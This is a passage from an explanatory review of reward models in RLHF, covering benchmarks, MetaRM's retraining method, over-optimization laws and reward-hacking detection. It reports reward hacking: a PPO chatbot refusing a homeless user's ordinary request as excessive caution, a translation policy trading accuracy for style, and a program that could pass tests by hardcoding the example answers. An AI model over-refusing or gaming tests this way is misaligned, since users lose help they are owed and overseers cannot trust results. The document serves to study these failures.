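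Forum training was still useful as a starting point. When the team fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 annotated pairs, prior forum training raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes from 64.8% to 66.7% and on a coding test from 60.8% to 69.3%. With 800,000 annotated pairs, the gains were mostly smaller. The team concluded that for subjective judgements, better annotation and better ways of modeling preferences matter more than further scaling, which leaves the problem of noisy labels described in Part II unsolved.

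### How accuracy can mislead

All these comparisons assume that a reward model with higher test accuracy will train a better chatbot. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) questioned this assumption in *RMB*. Binghai Wang is again a joint first author, and Qiu is not an author. *RMB* collects more than 18,000 pairs across 49 kinds of request and adds a harder test in which the reward model must rank one good answer above every worse answer in a list. This test is closer to practical use, where a reward model often has to pick the best of many samples.

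GPT-4o, as the reward model, got 81.5% of helpfulness pairs right but only 63.9% of the lists. Much of the drop is arithmetic, because a judge that gets each independent comparison right 81.5% of the time would get two in a row right 66% of the time. Still, on outside benchmarks, the list scores correlated more closely than the pair scores with the quality of the answers that reward models selected. RMB's rankings also correlated more closely with that quality than RewardBench's did.

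RMB has its own bias because GPT-4 supplied the labels. Human annotators agreed with those labels on 75.4% of a sample of helpfulness pairs. A reward model that always agreed with the annotators would score about 75%, so GPT-4o's higher score must partly reflect preferences it shares with GPT-4.

Different benchmarks can also rank the same reward models in opposite orders. On RMB, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 scored 0.69 and the 27-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 scored 0.60. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite order, with 73.1 for the smaller model and 75.8 for the larger. It also found that a reward model with a high benchmark score can still train a much worse chatbot if it comes from a different model family than the policy. Part II avoids that problem because its reward models and policies all come from Llama 2.

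A reward model can also pick the right answer for a bad reason. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Binghai Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied language models that write out reasons before choosing between two answers. Qiu is not an author. They split human annotators' explanations into separate points and measured how many each model's reasons covered. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the human-preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini's coverage was almost 50% lower. In one case, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters. Both models chose the right answer, but o3-mini praised that answer's emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length, while o3 pointed out that the other answer broke the limit.

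Training only on whether the final choice was right made the reasons worse. Average coverage fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of reasons in which the model praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the team also rewarded the model for matching human reasons, coverage rose to 37%. Accuracy also improved, with the larger of two models rising from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons.

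The team calls right choices with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", which usually means that a model strategically pretends to share its developers' goals. The experiments show that models rely on shortcuts, which does not require pretence. Written reasons may also fail to reflect what determined the choice, so better coverage does not prove better judgement. Part II's reward models output only a number, so finding their shortcuts requires test pairs in which the shortcut favours the worse answer, as in RM-Bench's hard cases.

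## MetaRM: retraining the reward model as the policy changes

Contrastive learning changes a reward model once, before PPO starts. MetaRM addresses the distribution shift that occurs as PPO changes the policy. The Fudan team wanted to run PPO in several rounds and retrain the reward model between them without paying for new human labels. Part II introduced the method, and *MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, May 2024) reported further tests.

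### Rewards that draw closer together

Dou and colleagues picked 1,000 prompts at random, sampled two answers to each from the policy, and computed the difference between the two rewards. The variance of these differences fell as PPO went on. The team concluded that the reward model was losing its ability to tell answers apart.

Another possible explanation is that two samples from a trained policy resemble each other more than two samples from the SFT model do, because PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the answers are about equally good, nearly equal rewards are correct. To find out which explanation holds, the team would have needed people to compare the policy's later answers, which is the labeling it wanted to avoid.

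### The difference function and the four steps

To measure how well a reward model separates answers, the team samples k answers s₁, …, s_k to a prompt x and computes

J = (2 / k²) · Σ σ(|r(x, s_i) − r(x, s_j)|),

where the sum runs over every pair of answers. With two answers, J is 0.25 when the rewards are equal and 0.37 when they differ by 1, and it approaches 0.5 as the gap grows.

Because J uses the absolute value of the difference between two scores, it does not depend on which answer is better. If the reward model scores a padded answer above a better, shorter one, raising J widens that mistaken gap. J also increases fastest when the gap is close to zero, so raising it most strongly separates answers that may deserve equal scores. Doubling every reward also raises J without changing any rankings.

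Human judgement enters through the original preference pairs. Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute J on a batch of fresh answers from the policy.
2. Move the reward model's parameters θ in the direction that raises J, which gives temporary parameters θ′ = θ + a · ∇J(θ), where a is the step size.
3. Compute the ordinary loss L on a batch of original preference pairs, using θ′.
4. Return to the original parameters and apply the gradient from step 3 to them: θ_new = θ − b · ∇L(θ′), where b is the ordinary learning rate.

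The name comes from meta-learning, a family of methods that train a model to adapt well to new tasks or data. Some of these methods use this kind of look-ahead step.

### Which pairs gain weight

Wang and colleagues argue that the look-ahead makes the reward model learn more from preference pairs that agree with the wider gaps and less from pairs that conflict with them. A one-parameter model is enough to test this.

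Suppose the reward is θ · f, where f measures a feature of the answer, such as its level of detail, and θ is 1. The policy writes two answers whose values of f differ by 1, so their rewards also differ by 1. The slope of J with respect to θ is then half of 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.098. With a step size of 10, the temporary parameter is 1 + 10 × 0.098 = 1.98.

Suppose the two answers in each of two preference pairs also differ by 1 in f. The annotator chose the answer with the higher f in the agreeing pair and the one with the lower f in the conflicting pair. A pair's weight is the size of the slope of its loss, which equals one minus the probability the model assigns to the pair's label.

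| Pair | Weight at θ = 1 | Weight at θ′ = 1.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Conflicting | 0.73 | 0.88 |

This is the opposite of the claim. Step 2 has already widened the gap, so the model has little left to learn from the agreeing pair, while the conflicting pair now counts as a larger error. A step size of 1 changes the weights less, to 0.25 and 0.75, but in the same direction.

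The effect on training is also the opposite of what the team wanted. Suppose 73% of the preference pairs agree and 27% conflict. Ordinary training would settle at θ = 1, where the upward push (0.73 × 0.27) equals the downward push (0.27 × 0.73). At the temporary parameter, the upward push is 0.73 × 0.12, or 0.09, and the downward push is 0.27 × 0.88, or 0.24. The update therefore lowers θ and narrows the gap.

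The published argument seems to contain a sign error. The team expands the loss at θ′ and finds an extra term, the dot product of the gradients of L and J. It takes this term to be large when lowering L and raising J move the parameters in the same direction. But lowering L means moving against its gradient, so the dot product is negative in that case.

Even so, both papers report that MetaRM widened the gaps in practice. On a scale normalized from 0 to 1, most of the ordinary reward model's gaps fell below 0.2, while MetaRM's were larger and more spread out. The cause must be something the one-parameter model leaves out. A real network has billions of parameters, and the fresh answers and the preference pairs do not differ along one shared feature. The code may also depart from the printed steps. For instance, keeping the temporary parameters instead of returning to the original ones would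 widen the gaps directly.

Dou and colleagues found that MetaRM's accuracy on held-out preference pairs stayed close to that of ordinary training, with minor fluctuations, so the extra step did little harm to what the reward model had learned from the labels. But those pairs do not come from the changed policy, so the result doesn't show whether the wider score gaps between the policy's new answers favor the better ones.

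### Results by round

The team compared the policy after each round with the SFT model on 100 prompts per task. The table gives GPT-4's verdicts, leaving out ties.

| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 won, 12 lost | 39 won, 9 lost | 51 won, 38 lost |
| 2 | 65 won, 4 lost | 62 won, 5 lost | 55 won, 30 lost |
| 3 | 69 won, 3 lost | 73 won, 4 lost | 67 won, 19 lost |
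| 4 | 64 won, 5 lost | 67 won, 6 lost | 78 won, 17 lost |
| 5 | not run | not run | 72 won, 20 lost |

Human judges produced the same pattern, with peaks of 72, 69 and 77 wins in the same rounds. On dialogue, the gains between the first and third rounds are far too large to be due to chance. The final drops of five or six points could be due to chance, so they are weak evidence for the upper limit the team infers from them.

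The team used the best round for each task when comparing with other methods. The vanilla PPO results appear in both papers, and the May paper added a comparison with direct preference optimization (DPO).

| Opponent | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla PPO | 54 won, 15 lost | 65 won, 5 lost | 62 won, 31 lost |
| DPO | 49 won, 35 lost | 58 won, 7 lost | 59 won, 35 lost |

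Only the harmlessness result against DPO could easily be due to chance. If the two chatbots were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in six. But picking the best round after seeing the scores biases the comparison in MetaRM's favor. A larger problem is that the winning policies seem to have had two or three more rounds of PPO than the baseline, since Dou and colleagues report that the reward curve in round one nearly coincides with that of vanilla PPO. The published comparisons include no run that continued PPO with the ordinary reward model for as many rounds, so they can't separate the effect of MetaRM from the effect of more training.

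The summary scores are also limited because GPT-4's instructions for judging summaries covered potential harm but not accuracy or completeness. The human verdicts are better evidence here because those judges considered quality and usefulness as well as harm.

The two papers also describe the set-up differently. Part II describes an SFT model trained for one pass on 96,000 conversations, and the May paper describes two passes on 52,000. The May paper's dialogue prompt for GPT-4 is about harm, while Part II's is broader. Yet every win and loss that appears in both papers is identical, so at least one of the descriptions is probably wrong.

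To test MetaRM on unfamiliar requests, the team took the prompts for J from Oasst1 and PKU-SafeRLHF but kept the preference labels from HH-RLHF. MetaRM again beat the SFT model and vanilla PPO, by somewhat smaller margins. This may be MetaRM's most useful application, since developers often have plenty of prompts from a new domain but no labels. But J adds no information about what people in that domain prefer, so MetaRM can't learn, for example, that medical users want more caution than HH-RLHF's annotators did.

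### Signs of over-optimization

In round four on dialogue, the reward kept growing, but perplexity, which had fallen in the previous round, rose and then dipped slightly. Wang and colleagues wrote that the reward "may not be entirely reliable" in later rounds. One would expect reward hacking to produce rising reward and unstable text, but perplexity alone cannot establish that it occurred. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that they still needed GPT-4 or human judges to decide when to stop.

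Part II's appendix on translation contains a more visible example. The team trained a reward model on translation preferences and ran PPO against it. One English test sentence describes a family that has been prominent and well-to-do in a middle-western city for three generations. After 500 steps of PPO, the Chinese translation conveys all of this. After 800, the team notes, the phrase for the city is clumsy. After 1,000, the translation is in classical Chinese, garbles the location and describes the family's standing as only above average. The policy seems to have kept gaining literary style after it began to lose accuracy, although a few selected sentences cannot show how common this was.

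Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had already measured this kind of decline at OpenAI. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth, used it to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They could then optimize against a small model and watch the true score. With PPO, the true score followed

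R(d) = d · (α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors overtake it. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the true score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and is back to zero when d reaches 7.4. Larger reward models had a smaller β. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, though the three authors caution that this may depend on their settings.

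DPO also has this problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits the win rates of methods that, like DPO, train no separate reward model.

The formula also suggests why several rounds might help. If developers split the distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the true score becomes

R(d) = d · (α − β log d + β log k).

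In the example, covering a distance of 7.4 in four rounds would give a score of 5.1 instead of zero. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton assume that each new reward model learns from fresh human feedback and that α and β stay the same from round to round. MetaRM has no fresh feedback, so if its new reward model shares the old one's errors, the four rounds amount to one long run and the gain disappears. In another of their experiments, four passes through the same comparisons gave no better true score than one pass, while one pass through four times as much data gave a much better score.

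More recent work puts a ceiling on what a fixed set of labels can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved that in a simplified model

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality among possible answers, not the logistic function. K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. More optimization helps only until K reaches the logarithm. MetaRM leaves M unchanged, so on this account extra rounds cannot raise the limit.

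More labels of the same kind would not raise the ceiling much either. With p = 1 and the 161,000 HH-RLHF training pairs that the May paper reports, the ceiling is 5.04σ, and doubling the number of pairs raises it to 5.17σ. But the proof assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing how good the answers are. It does not cover labels collected on an improved policy's own answers, so fresh feedback between rounds could still help.

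Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. The predicted dependence on M accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gain, though for the smallest reward models a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. They added comparisons by adding prompts, so the experiment does not separate the effect of more labels from that of more varied prompts. They selected or reweighted sampled answers rather than training a policy.

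### Why the size of the gaps matters

The worry behind MetaRM, that shrinking reward differences hold back training, later gained theoretical support. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied reward variance, which measures how widely the rewards vary among a policy's answers to one prompt. They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

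V^(−1/3),

where V is the reward variance at the start, averaged over the training prompts. If V falls to one eighth, this minimum time doubles. The limit applies to the true reward as well, however accurate the reward model is, because policy-gradient methods such as PPO learn from the contrast between answers. When all likely answers score about the same, there is hardly any contrast to learn from.

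To test this, Razin and colleagues took a ground-truth reward model and compressed its scores without changing their order. The resulting model ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.111. It raised the true reward of a 2.8-billion-parameter policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did, including one that had a variance of 0.630 and ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. But over longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner with the less accurate models and could fall.

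High variance does not help if the reward model scores worse responses higher. In a second experiment, a public reward model called RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest rise in its own reward, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match. MetaRM has the same risk, because J increases with the gaps between scores whether or not those gaps are correct.

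A change of scale can also look like better separation. Multiplying every reward by 2 multiplies the variance by 4, which is why Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on one scale before comparing them. In PPO with a fixed KL penalty, doubling the rewards shifts the balance between reward and penalty as much as halving the penalty would. Some of the benefit of a wider spread of rewards could therefore come from a looser constraint on the policy.

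### Detecting reward hacking

MetaRM lacks a cheap signal for when to stop. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, proposed one and tested it in a similar setting, with Llama 2 7B, ShareGPT conversations and HH-RLHF among their models and data. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a short list of features before scoring it. Training maximizes

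I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y),

where X is the pair of answers, S their compressed features and Y the human preference. I stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The first term favors features that predict the preference, and the second penalizes whatever else the features retain about the answers. The aim is to squeeze out incidental details that the policy could later exploit.

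The detector measures how far each of the policy's answers is from the SFT model's answers in this compressed space, using Mahalanobis distance. This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the SFT answers vary little. The detector flags an answer if less than 1% of SFT answers would be at least that far away. With an ordinary reward model, the share of flagged answers stayed low early in PPO and then rose sharply. The policy's win rates against the SFT model also fell late in training.

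The flagged answers largely matched those that GPT-4 identified as hacked, based on signs such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition. Part II gives an example of excessive caution. When a homeless user said they wanted to live in a Walmart, the vanilla PPO chatbot replied that it was an AI and could not provide any information. The chatbot trained with label smoothing and a margin advised against living in a store without permission and suggested local organizations that could help find shelter.

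On Llama 2 7B, policies trained with InfoRM won 58.5% of helpfulness comparisons against policies trained with an ordinary reward model and lost 13.9%. On harmlessness they won 63.6% and lost 7.6%. Most of the harmlessness gap disappeared when Miao and colleagues added a KL penalty, a standard safeguard, to training with the ordinary model. InfoRM then won 34.9% and lost 28.4%. Adding a penalty on the Mahalanobis distance widened InfoRM's lead again, to 42.8% wins and 16.1% losses.

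The detector measures how unusual an answer is, so it could flag a policy that has learned a better way to answer, and it might miss one that exploits the reward model with ordinary-looking answers. For MetaRM, it could still serve as a warning that a round has gone too far, and it would cost less than having people or GPT-4 judge every round.

### Rewards from a compiler

Some tasks don't require a learned reward model. In the last appendix to Part II, Wang and colleagues describe training a model to write programs with PPO and feedback from a compiler. Their one example is a function that counts the ways to obtain one string from another by deleting letters, such as the three ways to get "rabbit" from "rabbbit". The SFT model wrote an incomplete recursive program, while the PPO model wrote a program that ran successfully.

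A compiler does not favor long or polite answers, so the policy cannot exploit that kind of bias. But a program can run and still give the wrong result. A stricter reward would require correct output on test cases, though a policy can exploit those too if there are few of them. The task came with two worked examples, whose answers are 3 and 5. A program could pass both by checking for those two inputs and returning the matching number, without counting anything.

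Wang and colleagues thought the main difficulty was that the policy rarely writes a correct program and so rarely earns a reward. Reward variance theory explains why this slows learning. If a program earns 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the variance is q(1 − q), where q is the policy's chance of success. The variance is 0.25 when the policy succeeds half the time but only about 0.01 when it succeeds 1% of the time. So even a perfectly accurate reward can give PPO very little to learn from on hard problems.
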